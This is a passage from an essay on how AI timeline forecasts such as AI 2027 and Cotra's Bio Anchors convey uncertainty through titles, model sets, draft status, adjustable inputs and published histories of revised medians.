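One commenter suggested that readers would have found it harder to ignore the uncertainty if the scenario's title had been "AI 2027–2047". Even that range would have been too narrow, because Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later 80% ranges for superintelligence both span more than a century. A range that wide conveys their uncertainty but is hard to use. Probabilities for a few specific years are more helpful, since people can compare them with the threshold for a particular decision. Both formats are still open to Yudkowsky's objection to Bio Anchors, that putting wide intervals around a bad estimate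 does not make it a good one.

Gregory Lewis, another participant in the discussion of titotal's critique, argued that important decisions call for a wide set of models. He would include some in which progress slows or stops, and would give AI 2027's model very little weight. The timelines forecast showed three sets of results at the top, with FutureSearch's median about five years later than the others. But all three used the same basic equations, and people still focused on 2027. Lewis's wider set would show more of the real disagreement, though readers would still need some basis for weighting the models.

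The carbon-fibre flowchart worked because its conditional scenarios showed readers how to respond to events without predicting which would happen. AI 2027 had two endings for a similar reason. Lifland told AXRP that the team worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. But both endings begin with the same events in 2027, so having two didn't convey any uncertainty about the date. The group's next large scenario, named in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as *AI 2040: Plan A*, also has a year in its title.

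Cotra's experience suggests that calling a report a draft does little to limit its influence. She released Bio Anchors as a draft in September 2020, and by the end of 2021 it was important enough for Yudkowsky to attack at length. Keeping it entirely within Open Philanthropy would have prevented much of the public confusion. But the people deciding how to spend the foundation's money would still have relied on it, and fewer outsiders could have told them that its estimate of algorithmic progress was too low. Limiting circulation makes more sense when the information itself is dangerous, as with an unpublished technique, than when the danger is that the model is wrong.

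Adjustable inputs let readers replace guesses they disagree with. Cotra provided them in 2020, but Alexander says this worked less well than she might have hoped, since the model still gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as today's median. Readers also need to know which inputs are worth changing. The AI Futures Project's trouble with the press shows how much the default matters. The group made Kokotajlo's inputs the default to reduce confusion, but the site could also open with both forecasters' results side by side.

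With any of these formats, forecasters can publish their old dates next to the new ones, which Samuelson did not do. The AI Futures Project now lists its members' medians for human-level AI as far back as 2018. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022, then became later, reaching December 2030 by January 2026. In April the project moved its forecasts earlier again and said it tentatively planned to update them every quarter. Unlike Samuelson's dates, Kokotajlo's have moved in both directions. His median became about two and a half years later in the nine months after AI 2027 came out, so readers can see from the list that a single year deserves little weight.
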